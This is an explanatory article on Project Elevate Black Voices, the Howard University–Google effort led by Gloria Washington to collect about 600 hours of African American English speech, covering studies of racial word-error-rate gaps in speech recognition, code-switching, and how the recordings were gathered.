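# Gloria Washington and Project Elevate Black Voices, the Howard–Google speech dataset

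## Why speech recognition makes more errors with Black American speakers

Speech recognition systems make more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. A related problem is that Google's existing recordings contained little natural African American English (AAE), the rule-governed varieties of English common in many Black American communities. Project Elevate Black Voices (Project EBV), a partnership between Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., responds to both problems. Its team collected about 600 hours of AAE to improve speech recognition for Black users. In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Google's Courtney Heldreth (2023) named the Howard computer scientist Gloria Washington as principal investigator.

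### Speech recognition and word error rate

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, dictation programs and automatic captions all depend on it. Developers usually train an ASR system on recordings paired with transcripts. The system predicts the words in a recording, and the training program compares the prediction with the transcript and adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the correct words more probable. OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used model, on about 680,000 hours of such pairs, according to *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). Other models, such as wav2vec 2.0, first learn patterns of sound from audio alone and need transcripts only later. Either way, a system tends to do best on the kinds of speech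 that were common in its training recordings.

Older systems generally have two components. An acoustic model estimates which sounds, and so which words, a stretch of audio could represent. A language model estimates which sequences of words are likely. The acoustic model may score "their" and "there" equally, and the language model then selects the one that fits the surrounding words. Many newer systems train a single network to do both.

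The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system substitutes, D the number it drops, I the number it inserts, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a speaker says "she be working late at the store Friday" and the system writes "she been walking late at the store". It replaced "be" with "been" and "working" with "walking", and dropped "Friday". That makes three errors in eight words, a WER of 37.5%. The measure gives every error the same weight, whether or not it changes the meaning.

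### African American English

AAE has its own grammar and pronunciation. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers on the subject, describes it as a rule-governed variety that differs by region, age and gender. David Green, who works on the project at Howard, likewise said in the university's student newspaper, The Hilltop, that the speech the team studies includes regional terms, idioms and pronunciations (*Google and Howard pair up to tackle racial disparities*). Not every Black American speaks AAE, and those who do use its features to different degrees.

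One well-known grammatical feature of AAE is habitual "be". "She be working late" means that she regularly works late, not that she is working late now. A system that writes "been" or "is" instead loses that distinction. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites 2020 research by Martin and Tang that linked ASR errors to this use of "be".

Pronunciation is a second source of errors. Speakers of AAE often leave out the last consonant of a cluster at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". This can also remove the "-ed" sound from a past tense. "Walked" ends in a "kt" sound, and without the "t" it is hard to tell from "walk". Lucretia Williams, a Howard researcher on the project, told Washingtonian magazine that the "-ed" is sometimes missing from words in her published quotes, which she attributes to transcription software.

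Mojarad and Tang note that speakers of other kinds of English also reduce consonant clusters, although dialects differ in where they do it. They cite earlier work that found reduction raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 by a small but significant amount. In their own tests, which left out "-ed" forms, they examined what Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 compute internally from a word. These internal signals distinguished reduced from full pronunciations with high accuracy, and even the reduced forms kept traces of the missing consonant. The audio may therefore contain much of the information needed for a correct transcript, even when the final text is wrong.

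### The 2020 study of five companies

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the main early measurement of the racial gap. The researchers tested the speech-to-text systems that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft offered at the time. They took interviews with 73 Black speakers from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection. These speakers lived in Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, D.C.; and Rochester, New York. The 42 white speakers were interviewed in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California.

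The team cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched them by speaker age, gender and snippet length. This left 2,141 snippets for each group, 19.8 hours in total. The average word error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, with 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, with 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest rate of any group, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women.

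The difference in how often transcripts were unusable was larger than the difference in average error rates. If a transcript is considered unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the snippets from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

In August 2025, Washingtonian reported the study's gaps as 22 percent for Apple, 15 percent for Amazon and 12 percent for Google, but these are percentage points. Apple's error rate was 45% for Black speakers and 23% for white speakers, so it was almost double for Black speakers. Two other sources support the Google figure. NBC DFW, a Texas television station, quoted Stanford's accuracy figure of 69% for Google's system with Black speakers, which corresponds to a WER of 0.31. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, a 2023 Google paper, Garg,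 Huo and colleagues put that system's performance at around 1.6 times worse for Black users, which implies a WER of roughly 0.19 for white users and a gap of 12 points. Amazon's accuracy with Black speakers was also 69%, so a gap of 15 points would mean a WER of 0.16 for white speakers, which fits the finding by Koenecke and colleagues that every company's system had nearly twice the error rate for Black speakers.

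To find the cause, the researchers examined the language model and the acoustic model separately. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, because the systems could produce 98 to 99% of the words in the human transcripts for both groups. The companies' language models were not public, so the team used GPT-2 and two similar models as stand-ins and measured their perplexity, roughly the number of reasonable ways to continue a phrase. Lower perplexity means better prediction. GPT-2 scored 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' sentences should, if anything, have been easier to transcribe. The researchers attribute the lower score partly to the Black speakers using fewer different words.

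They then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and then a lot of the". The gap remained:

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

With the words held constant, the remaining difference was in how people said them: their vowels, rhythm, pitch and dropped consonants. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused the extra errors, probably because the companies had trained them on too little audio from Black speakers. A count of dialect features in 150 snippets from the Black speakers supports this conclusion. The average snippet had 47 words and contained 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar. Error rates also rose with the density of these features.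 The Rochester speakers used the fewest, and their median WER of 0.20 was close to the rates in California.

The language model may still cause some of the errors, because the identical phrases were short and ordinary and could hardly include constructions that only AAE speakers use. When the team gave GPT-2 the AAE sentence "he a pastor", its perplexity was 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". Such constructions can cause errors, but they were too rare in these recordings to account for most of the gap.

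Geography is a more serious limitation, since the Black speakers lived in the East and the white speakers in California. The authors thought region was unlikely to explain the difference in error rates, because errors were linked to dialect features and results were similar in two very different places in California. They still asked for a comparison within one region.

### Later measurements of the gap

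In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on African American and white speakers from Washington State. The mean word error rate across the systems was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was ten percentage points for Google's system and two for Amazon's, while IBM's had the same error rate for both groups. This evidence is thin because each group had only four speakers, they read word lists, and the tests date from 2022.

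In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of nine recent models with downloadable weights, using about 26,000 recordings of US speakers reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group with all nine models, and the difference from white speakers was statistically significant for eight of them.

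The exception was Whisper-large-v3, with error rates of 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for white speakers. This near-parity is less impressive because Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer model, made fewer errors with both groups, with error rates of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Black users would get better transcripts from the Qwen model even though its error rate for them is three times its rate for white users. Anyone claiming that a system has become "fairer" needs to consider both the error rates and the relative gap between groups, because one can fall while the other rises.

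The racial gap persists, at least in current models with public weights. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that it widened in newer models that contain a large language model, though such a model is trained mostly on written text and might penalise AAE. Their speakers read prepared sentences, so the test covers accent and recording conditions but little of habitual "be" or other AAE grammar. The results also don't show how the commercial assistants from Apple, Amazon and Google perform today.

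### Code-switching and the shortage of natural recordings

People respond to these errors by code-switching, moving away from AAE towards standard American English so that a device will transcribe their words correctly. Google's researchers had documented the habit before the partnership with Howard began. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users in or near seven US cities to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. This is evidently the diary study Heldreth later described to The Hilltop, which gave its length as "several weeks".

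Of the 30 participants, 28 said they changed their speech for voice technology, and 23 reported frustration when it made errors. The paper reports that participants felt "othered", meaning that the errors made the technology seem made for somebody else. One young woman from Baltimore said that "it doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak".

Not all participants felt this way. Six of the 30 said that their race came to mind when an error occurred. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to modify their speech because the technology does not understand people of their racial group, while nine disagreed. The study recruited only people who already believed that their way of speaking caused errors, and it had no white comparison group. It describes the experience well for people who have it, but cannot show how common it is among Black users.

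Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 AAE speakers for *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities* and found some further practical burdens. One participant, who interviews Black patients for research, had to correct the automatic transcripts by hand. Another had given up talking to a Google Home device and left it to a daughter. The researchers call this "invisible labor" because error rates do not record it. For example, a user may get a perfect transcript only by making the effort to code-switch.

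Code-switching also affects the next generation of systems. When Google announced the partnership, Heldreth explained that Black users have become accustomed to altering their voices for ASR products, so recordings from those products rarely contain natural AAE. A company that trains on its own recordings will then have few examples of the speech its system handles badly, so the errors will continue and users will have reason to keep code-switching. Privacy and security policies further limit what Google can collect and use, which Heldreth considers a good restriction.

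Google's own data had a severe shortage of AAE. Only 5% of the voice-search recordings that Garg and colleagues examined came from southern states, where AAE is relatively common, and an automatic classifier labelled only 2% of those as AAE, or about one in a thousand of all the recordings. The classifier may have missed some AAE, and it could not count speech that users had already altered.

Speakers also adjust their speech to human listeners, so recording them outside a product does not automatically solve the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used only 48 of the more than 220 interviews in CORAAL, those in which the interviewer was African American and had a close relationship with the speaker. The others were left out because people may shift towards standard forms with a stranger or with an interviewer who is not African American.

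### Evidence that training on AAE lowers errors

Adding more training speech that isn't African American English (AAE) does not reliably reduce the gap in error rates. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) found that the gap can persist in models that first learn from large amounts of untranscribed audio, when that audio comes from a different kind of speech. Two experiments that used AAE itself had better results.

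In the first, Garg and colleagues tried to use the little AAE that Google had. They trained a classifier to recognise the dialect, partly on about 20 hours of CORAAL, and used it with rough location data to pick out about 8.4 million probable AAE recordings from a large store of voice queries. A larger ASR model transcribed the recordings automatically, and the team then fine-tuned, or further trained, a smaller recogniser on the results. Its WER on AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while its WER on mainstream American English stayed at 5.2%. The relative gap shrank from 25% to 15.4%.

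The improvement was modest, at half a percentage point. The same classifier had selected both the training and test recordings, so AAE that it failed to identify was missing from both. Fine-tuning on southern recordings alone produced the smallest gap, 10.9%, but this was partly because the WER for mainstream English had risen to 5.5%.

In *Gumbel-BEARD*, Wang, Shankar and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger effect with human transcripts. They fine-tuned two versions of Whisper on 137 hours of CORAAL interviews and tested them on 12 hours from speakers and a region not in the training set. Whisper-small's word error rate fell from 18.69% to 11.70%, and Whisper-medium's from 17.09% to 9.81%, or roughly 40% fewer errors. Adapting the models to the same audio without transcripts before fine-tuning lowered the rates further, to 11.01% and 9.25%.

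The models were not trained on the test speakers, so the gain cannot come from having learned particular voices. Some of it may come from training on the same corpus, since all the interviews share a format and a transcription style. Wang and colleagues also tested no white speakers on comparable material, so their result shows fewer errors with AAE but doesn't show whether the racial gap narrowed. Long interviews also differ from the brief requests people make to a phone or smart speaker, which is why Garg and colleagues had searched Google's voice queries for AAE instead of training their recogniser directly on CORAAL.

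## Gloria Washington's role and the terms of the partnership

Gloria Washington is an associate professor of computer science at Howard. She has a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science from George Washington University and an undergraduate degree from Lincoln University of Missouri, according to *Gloria Washington*, her speaker profile for the technology trade show CES. She worked in industry before joining Howard in about 2015. She said in Howard University's podcast episode *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 2* (2024) that she made the move so that Black students would know they could work in technology and create their own.

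Her earlier research was mostly about emotion. She runs Howard's Affective Biometrics Lab, which uses facial expressions, heart rate and other bodily signals to infer emotions such as happiness and frustration. In National Geographic's *Bonus Episode* (2021), she said that developers often forget that software should serve people. In her Howard University faculty profile, *Gloria Washington*, she calls Project EBV her most notable project and lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among her funders.

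As a postdoctoral researcher, Washington searched databases of millions of images to find out how diverse they were. The databases usually gave the numbers of men and women and of Black and white people, but no information about differences within those groups. In Howard University's *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 1* (2024), she explained that a system that learns only from pictures of short, light-skinned Black children may fail to recognise a tall, dark-skinned 13-year-old. By the same reasoning, a collection of Black voices from one city would be a poor sample of AAE. The Project EBV team therefore looked for speakers of different ages, genders and regional dialects.

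### The 2022 review of ASR bias

Washington had examined bias in automatic speech recognition (ASR) before Google announced the partnership. In *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), Mikel Ngueajio and Washington, both in Howard's computer science department, reviewed research on how ASR errors vary by race, gender, illness and disability. They searched for papers by keyword, selected them by hand and concentrated on the five years before March 2022. They knew of no earlier survey that dealt only with ASR and covered all of these groups.

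The section on race includes Koenecke and colleagues' study of five companies' systems and the Google diary study that Courtney Heldreth co-wrote. Washington therefore knew Heldreth's research by 2022. She and Ngueajio thought the diary study described the emotional harm caused by ASR errors well, but warned that it might be too small and too short to support informed decisions.

Other sections describe similar problems for other groups. In one study of only five people, the word error rate was 78% for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and 18% for the comparison group.

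Ngueajio and Washington concluded that researchers agree on the main cause of ASR bias, which is that training data contains too little speech from some groups. They surveyed several remedies:

- Developers can collect more varied recordings. The review calls this a well-documented way to reduce bias, but an expensive one.
- They can pool scarce recordings with plentiful ones. One team lowered error rates for people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects the muscles used in speech, by adding ordinary speech to the training data.
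- They can fine-tune an existing system on a more diverse dataset. In one experiment this lowered error rates but left the relative gap between groups unchanged.
- They can create a second version of each recording in an artificially altered voice and train the system to treat both versions alike. The reviewers considered the method underdeveloped, because listeners could easily tell that the altered speech was fake.
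- They can also measure bias more carefully, with statistical models that separate differences between groups from differences between individual speakers.

Some evidence in the review suggests that better representation may not be enough. One research team varied the share of women's voices in the recorded books used to train a speech system. Even when women read 70% of the material, the error rate was 9.6% for women and 8.3% for men.

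The review concludes that developers should prioritize accessibility and usability in ASR design. Ngueajio and Washington planned to study slang, idioms, tone and accents, test how ASR errors affect users' mood and confidence, and compare more of the available systems. They did not list collecting a new AAE dataset, so the review supports the reasoning behind Project EBV but is not a plan for it. The National Science Foundation and Amazon funded the review.

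### Who started and led the project

Published accounts differ on who started Project EBV. In 2023, The Hilltop reported that Heldreth started it, approached Howard because of its experience with Black culture, linguistics and history, and invited Washington and David Green to take part. In Google's announcement, Heldreth described early conversations in which she and Washington realised they were trying to solve similar problems, but did not say who had the idea. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) credits the idea to both women.

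In The Hilltop's August 2025 article *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users*, Washington said that the initiative had begun almost five years earlier with Heldreth, who had first identified the problem.

These accounts are compatible if Heldreth noticed the problem and contacted Howard, and the two researchers then planned the project together. They do not establish who first proposed recording a new dataset.

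The starting date is also uncertain. "Almost five years" before August 2025 would be late 2020, about three years before the announcement. Yet Heldreth described the project as in its infancy in September 2023. Washington may have been counting from her first discussions with Heldreth, which would have begun before she and Ngueajio published their review.

Washington's title changed too. Heldreth called her the principal investigator (the researcher with overall responsibility for a project), and Howard's podcast still used that title in September 2024. In its 2025 press release, Howard listed Washington and Heldreth as co-principal investigators and Lucretia Williams as project lead, but did not explain the difference. Responsibilities may have changed, or Howard may simply have chosen to recognise the senior researcher at each institution.

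Williams had a large part in the work. Washingtonian reported that she had spent much of the previous two years leading the effort. In Howard's release, Williams said she had wanted the community events to be a safe place to ask about data privacy. Howard Magazine names Washington and Williams as leaders, along with other researchers from Howard and Google. Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which Washington runs, describes Jazette Johnson, a former senior research scientist, as an integral member of the core team in the first year. The Hilltop reported in 2023 that the team had 13 people.

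### What Google and Howard each agreed to do

Heldreth set out the division of labour in the 2023 announcement:

| Google | Howard |
|---|---|
| Pays for the project | Recruits the participants |
| Provides the infrastructure for collecting recordings | Manages outside vendors |
| Does user research to gather the community's views | Coordinates work with other HBCUs |
| Obtains a licence to use the data commercially | Owns the dataset and maintains the repository |

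Google also agreed to study the risks of collecting speech and how best to protect participants. Howard owns the recordings and decides who else may have access, but the commercial licence lets Google use them to improve its products. Neither Google's announcement nor Howard's 2025 release states how much funding Google provided or how long the licence lasts, so it is hard to judge how good the deal was for Howard.

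Chase Howard, a first-year political science student, told The Hilltop that the project should lead to something tangible for students, such as internships that would give them influence at technology companies. The division of labour in the announcement includes no such commitment, though at least one graduate student, Sabrina Bramwell of the English department, has worked on the project.

### Why Google chose Howard over a data vendor

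Technology companies often hire outside vendors to collect speech. According to Heldreth, vendors that had collected data from underrepresented groups did not always know the culture well. Google wanted people from the community to lead the collection, and Howard had both AAE experts and computer scientists.

Trust was another reason. Darryl Wright, a member of Heldreth's team, found that Google needed recordings that better represented its users, but technology companies have struggled to get them because of concerns about trust. Green added that AAE belongs to a particular community and that people do not always want to share it, "at least not consciously". Participants who distrust the organisation recording them may refuse to take part, or may code-switch instead of speaking naturally and supply the kind of speech that Google already has.

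As part of the same argument, Heldreth told The Hilltop that Black people should own the data and that it "shouldn't be owned by a conglomerate or by Google". In a 2025 review of AAE research, Cunningham and colleagues found similar concerns about consent, ownership and the treatment of speech as a commodity on crowdsourcing platforms, and concluded that community consent and participation in governance remained underdeveloped in the field. Howard's ownership partly addresses these concerns by taking control away from the company that wants to use the recordings, though it does not give individual speakers a vote on how others use the recordings.

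Howard worked with outside companies on the transcripts and led the rest of the work itself. The case for putting a university in charge is plausible, but neither partner compared the results with recordings collected by a vendor, so the effect of Howard's leadership on the quality of the speech is unknown.

### Washington's aims and public views

Washington's main aim is for Black users not to have to change how they speak. She told The Hilltop that her Missouri dialect comes out when she is driving, listening to music and trying to find her way. She said she should be able to say, "Yo, can you find me some food?" instead of asking for the closest taco place. On Howard's podcast in 2024, she said that voice assistants in cars don't understand Black people and that the resulting distraction could cause a crash. The danger is plausible, but she gave no accident figures.

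Better transcription would solve only some of these problems. In the same podcast episode, Bramwell asked Apple's Siri to "get me to the crib", meaning home, and Siri offered directions to somewhere called "soul food crib". Siri had evidently recognised the word "crib" but not what Bramwell meant by it, a mistake that a word error rate doesn't measure. Recordings with accurate transcripts can help a system identify the words in AAE, but an assistant must also learn what they mean in a request.

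Washington has also said that poor speech recognition creates a kind of "imposter syndrome", the feeling of not really belonging, because the technology works for Black users only some of the time. She presented this as her own interpretation in NPR's *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English*, but she and Ngueajio had used nearly the same term in 2022 to summarise the feelings participants reported in Google's diary study.

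Washington's longer-term goal is an assistant that can code-switch and speak AAE to users who want it to. She hopes that students at Howard and other HBCUs will build such tools. This would require generating speech as well as recognizing it, and generation raises the question of whether Black users want a machine to imitate their speech. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied Black users of AI writing tools and discussed the tension between tools that leave out Black language and culture and tools that try to mimic them. An unconvincing imitation could make users feel more excluded. Washington's proposal partly accounts for this risk because users would choose whether the assistant spoke AAE.

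Washington said on Howard's podcast that the project's lessons about collecting dialects could also apply to African dialects and to people whose first language is not English, since voice assistants fail them too.

Washington also wants people outside the technology industry to have a say in how companies develop AI. In WorkingNation's *CES 2024*, she argued that community advocates and parents should join discussions of AI ethics because specialists overlook some of the ways the technology affects people. She similarly hopes that a group of HBCUs will eventually protect the Project EBV data.

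By 2025, Washington was also concerned about the physical effects of AI on Black communities. She told The Hilltop that she was worried about Memphis, Tennessee, where people have linked data centres to environmental problems. The Hilltop cited a Guardian report that Elon Musk had built a supercomputer there and powered it with 35 methane gas turbines without legal permission.

Washington said that Project EBV has no ties to AI data centres and that Howard keeps the dataset on campus servers. Her statement covers only where the university stores the recordings. Google is licensed to use the dataset to improve its products, and companies generally train speech models in data centres. Campus storage gives Howard more direct control over the original files, but it cannot prevent the environmental impact of training models on copies.

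## How the recordings were gathered and whom they cover

Project EBV researchers met possible participants at public events, then recorded them remotely by sending questions to their phones. This method let people answer in their own time and without an interviewer, but it also affected who joined and how they talked. More than 530 people from 32 states supplied about 600 hours of speech.

### Community events and recruitment

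The team held eight events around the country, according to *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence’s Bias*, an article in The Dig, Howard's news site, about a talk by Williams. At each event, Black panelists who lived and worked in the area led a discussion of Black culture, Black people's experiences with technology and the growing presence of AI. Attendees described their own experiences with AI and could ask about data privacy. The team introduced the recording study at the end and invited people to sign up, according to Howard University's June 2025 release.

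Williams wanted people to meet the researchers before deciding whether to record. In the Howard Magazine article *AI and HU*, Flannery quotes her concern that people would otherwise say "you're just taking our data". In The Root's *Google and Howard University Are Changing The Future Of Voice Technology*, Courtney Heldreth said care was also needed because voice recordings are biometric data, which can help identify a person. She also thought African Americans' distrust of technology was justified, given how others had collected data about them in the past.

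On Howard University's podcast in September 2024, Gloria Washington said that the team had visited Atlanta, Baltimore and Washington, D.C., and planned to go to Houston, Alabama and New Orleans. She was interested in Louisiana because people in New Orleans speak differently from people in the north of the state. The Hilltop later reported that the team had traveled from California to the Deep South.

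The team also worked with Black churches and other historically Black colleges and universities to find participants. In 2023, Washington talked about visiting Spelman and Morehouse, two such colleges in Atlanta, and The Hilltop published a link to an online sign-up form. Neither The Hilltop nor Howard's release gives the number of participants recruited each way.

### Questions, answers and payment

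Participants received ten questions a day for three weeks and recorded spoken answers to them. The published examples are informal:

- "How would you refer to this bowl of shrimp and grits?"
- "Fill in the blank – I wish a person ____."
- "What are your hobbies?"

David Green, the English professor on the team, said on the podcast that participants also talked about their favourite home cooking, family customs, how they do certain tasks and how they ask for things.

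Some of these questions prompt particular kinds of AAE. The picture of shrimp and grits could lead speakers to use regional names for food. "I wish a person would" is a familiar expression used to dare someone to try something, so a speaker who knows it can finish the sentence without thinking about grammar.

The team made many of the questions informal and specific to the Black community so that people would answer in their natural dialect. Linguists want to record how people talk when nobody is recording them, a problem they call the observer's paradox. A phone survey avoids the presence of an unfamiliar interviewer, but many Black users have learned to code-switch when speaking to a phone. A question about hobbies or home cooking at least gives them less reason to sound formal than a request to read a prepared sentence would.

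Finding out how well this worked would require counting AAE features across many answers, because some features are rare even in relaxed conversation. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, a linguist looked for five grammatical features of AAE in 500 turns from CORAAL interviews between people who knew each other well. Habitual "be" appeared in 14 turns, and a missing form of "to be", as in "she fun", in 32. Of the 100 five-turn passages that made up the sample, 37 contained none of the five features. A single answer without AAE grammar is therefore poor evidence that the speaker was code-switching.

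Washingtonian reported that participants could earn up to $599 for the three weeks. Someone who answered every question and earned the full amount would have received about $2.85 a question. If 530 people had each earned the maximum, the total would have been about $317,000. Williams told the magazine that researchers who study vulnerable communities often benefit more than the participants do, and she presented the payment as a way to avoid this. The team also sent participants a newsletter after completing the dataset.

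### Transcription and regional usage

A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. If a transcriber hears "she be working" and writes "she's working", a system trained on the transcript learns to make the same change.

Even professional transcribers make such mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites research showing that court reporters transcribe AAE far less accurately than their certification requires. A Black-owned company may be more likely to employ transcribers who know the dialect, but its ownership does not guarantee this, and those who speak one regional variety may not know another.

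Green's expertise was meant to help with this problem. In Heldreth's 2023 announcement, he said that "translation guides" would be important for understanding the nuances of Black speech. He also helped the team identify and categorise features of AAE dialects. On the podcast he pointed out that speech differs between Washington, D.C., and Maryland, and Baltimore has its own patterns. References to foods, restaurants and customs also vary. Green paid attention to a "chirp" that some speakers make before or after a sentence, or while deciding what to say, which he connected to African languages.

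His best-known example is "I quit school because of recess", which means "I don't play games". All the words are ordinary, so a transcriber could write the sentence correctly without understanding it. A guide would be more useful to someone interpreting the sentence, or to a developer whose assistant must respond to it. Other decisions affect the transcript directly, such as whether to write "walked" or "walk" when a speaker drops the final consonant but clearly means the past tense. If transcribers follow different rules, the system learns from contradictory examples, and its measured error rate will partly reflect spelling conventions.

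Cunningham and colleagues found that several studies had employed AAE speakers to label or check data, but that validation by experts in language and society was often limited. Project EBV planned for such expertise from the start, but the announcement did not describe what the guides contained, and it is unclear how closely the transcription company followed them.

### From 200 participants to 600 hours

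The team began collecting recordings in the summer of 2023. By October it had around 200 participants and expected to finish its first round of research in December. Recruitment continued, and the total passed 530.

The number of hours is harder to trace. Washington gave the figure of 600 in September 2024, before the trips to Houston, Alabama and New Orleans. Nine months later, Howard put "over 600" in the subtitle of its release. Washington may have been counting recordings the team expected to make, or Howard may have rounded down a larger total. The later trips may also have added few recordings, in which case the dataset would have less speech from Texas, Alabama and Louisiana than the team's travels suggest.

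The published totals allow some rough averages. All of the following are calculations from 600 hours, 530 speakers and 32 states, and neither Howard nor Google has published them as results:

| Calculation | Average |
|---|---|
| 600 hours ÷ 530 speakers | about 68 minutes a speaker |
| 10 questions × 21 days | 210 questions a speaker |
| 68 minutes ÷ 210 questions | about 19 seconds an answer, if everyone answered everything |
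| 530 speakers ÷ 32 states | about 17 speakers a state |
| 600 hours ÷ 32 states | about 19 hours a state |

Green described participants as talking "for a minute or so" about a topic. At one minute per answer, the average speaker would have answered only 68 of the 210 questions. Most answers were probably shorter than that, or many people skipped questions. This matters to developers because 210 short answers from one person would cover more topics, while 68 long ones would contain more connected speech.

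### The team's case study

Jazette Johnson, Williams, Jaye Nias, Saurav Aryal and Washington wrote about the collection in *Centering Black Voices*, a case study for CHI 2025, a major conference on how people interact with computers. According to its subtitle, the paper offers lessons and reflections from a large-scale collection of AAVE, another name for AAE, at a historically Black university. Johnson presented it in Yokohama, Japan, according to Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. A Google award and a grant from the US Office of Naval Research supported the work.

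Project members wrote the study, and the company that paid for the dataset helped fund the study. The project members are well placed to explain how the recordings were collected, but an outside evaluation would be better evidence of the recordings' quality.

Williams told Flannery she had learned that trust is a large part of the work, and that relationships are easier to build once researchers leave their desks and talk to organisations and communities.

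### How well the speakers represent AAE

Howard's release, Washingtonian and The Hilltop do not break down the final group by age, gender or regional dialect, so it is hard to tell from them whether the team found the range of speakers it wanted.

The average number of speakers per state is a poor substitute for the actual count in each state. Georgia might have 100 speakers and another state only one, and both would count towards the 32 states. Even the average of 17 speakers would be a small sample for a state, with only about three people in each group if divided between men and women in three age groups.

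It is also unclear what counts as representing a state. Eight events could reach 32 states only if people travelled to them or joined in other ways. Students at an HBCU come from many parts of the country, so one campus visit could add several states. A count by current address could also put people in the wrong dialect region, since someone who grew up in Mississippi and moved to Maryland might still sound more like people from Mississippi.

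The recruitment methods could have skewed the sample too. People who attend a discussion of AI and Black culture may be more interested in technology than most. Those recruited through universities are likely to be younger and more educated, while churches may have brought in some older participants. People with strong privacy concerns could still refuse to record after hearing the team's answers. Payment probably attracted some people with little interest in technology, but participants needed a phone and the patience to answer daily questions for three weeks.

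The dataset may also have a gap in social class, which The Hilltop did not list among the team's targets. Use of AAE varies with class, and speakers with less experience of standard American English may find it harder to code-switch. Williams told The Hilltop that an ASR error could become "a life or death situation" if someone calling for help had a strong accent and could not code-switch. Such speakers have the most to gain from better ASR, so a dataset with few of them would miss some of the most important cases.

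Washington has acknowledged that the coverage is incomplete. "We didn't get everything," she told The Hilltop, "but we started to try to capture it".

### Comparison with CORAAL

The main alternative to Howard's dataset is CORAAL, the public collection of interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used to measure the racial gap. Kendall and Farrington (2023) describe it in *The Corpus of Regional African American Language* as the first public corpus of African American speech. It contains recordings and time-aligned transcripts, which show when a speaker said each part. Anyone can download it free for non-commercial use.

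CORAAL has detailed records of its speakers. Online Resources for African American Language, the University of Oregon project that hosts it, describes eight components with 221 main speakers:

| Place | Recorded | Speakers | Ages or birth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 1968–69 | 68 | born 1891–1958 |
| Washington, D.C. | 2015–17 | 48 | four age groups |
| Detroit, Michigan | mainly 1966 | 40 | born 1887–1957 |
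| Princeville, North Carolina | 2003–04 | 16 | aged 19–83 |
| Rochester, New York | 2016–17 | 14 | aged 24–80 |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 2017 | 13 | aged 22–40 |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017 and 2019 | 12 | aged 21–83 |
| Lower East Side, New York City | 2008–09 | 10 | aged 24–84 |

These records show CORAAL's weaknesses. Just over half the speakers come from Washington, D.C., and almost half were recorded in the 1960s. The corpus covers only four states and the capital, with no component from west of Atlanta. Many of the Atlanta speakers had moved there from other places, so a city or state label can be misleading.

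CORAAL's researchers didn't choose speakers at random either. For the newer Washington recordings, they found people through friends of friends, but sought speakers for each combination of four age groups and three social classes. The two Washington components and the Detroit one include 80 men and 76 women in total, according to Mojarad and Tang. A researcher can therefore check whether an ASR system does worse with older men or working-class women, for example. The same test with Howard's dataset would require similar information about each speaker.

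Howard's dataset has about 2.4 times as many speakers as CORAAL, and about four times as much audio as the 149 hours of CORAAL that Wang and colleagues used for training and testing. Its recordings are also more recent, all dating from 2023 or later, and the 32 states should give it a much wider geographical range.

CORAAL also differs in the type of speech, since it consists mostly of long conversations. The 48 interviews in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* average about 340 turns each. People in conversation interrupt, respond to each other and tell stories, and they may relax as they go on. A system that transcribes meetings or medical interviews has to handle this kind of speech, and short answers to prompts give it fewer examples to learn from.

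Prompted answers are closer in length to what people say to a phone or smart speaker, which suits Google's purpose. But they differ from requests, because someone describing a hobby has no reason to say "play", "call" or "find me". Green's questions about how people ask for things may have produced some similar phrases.

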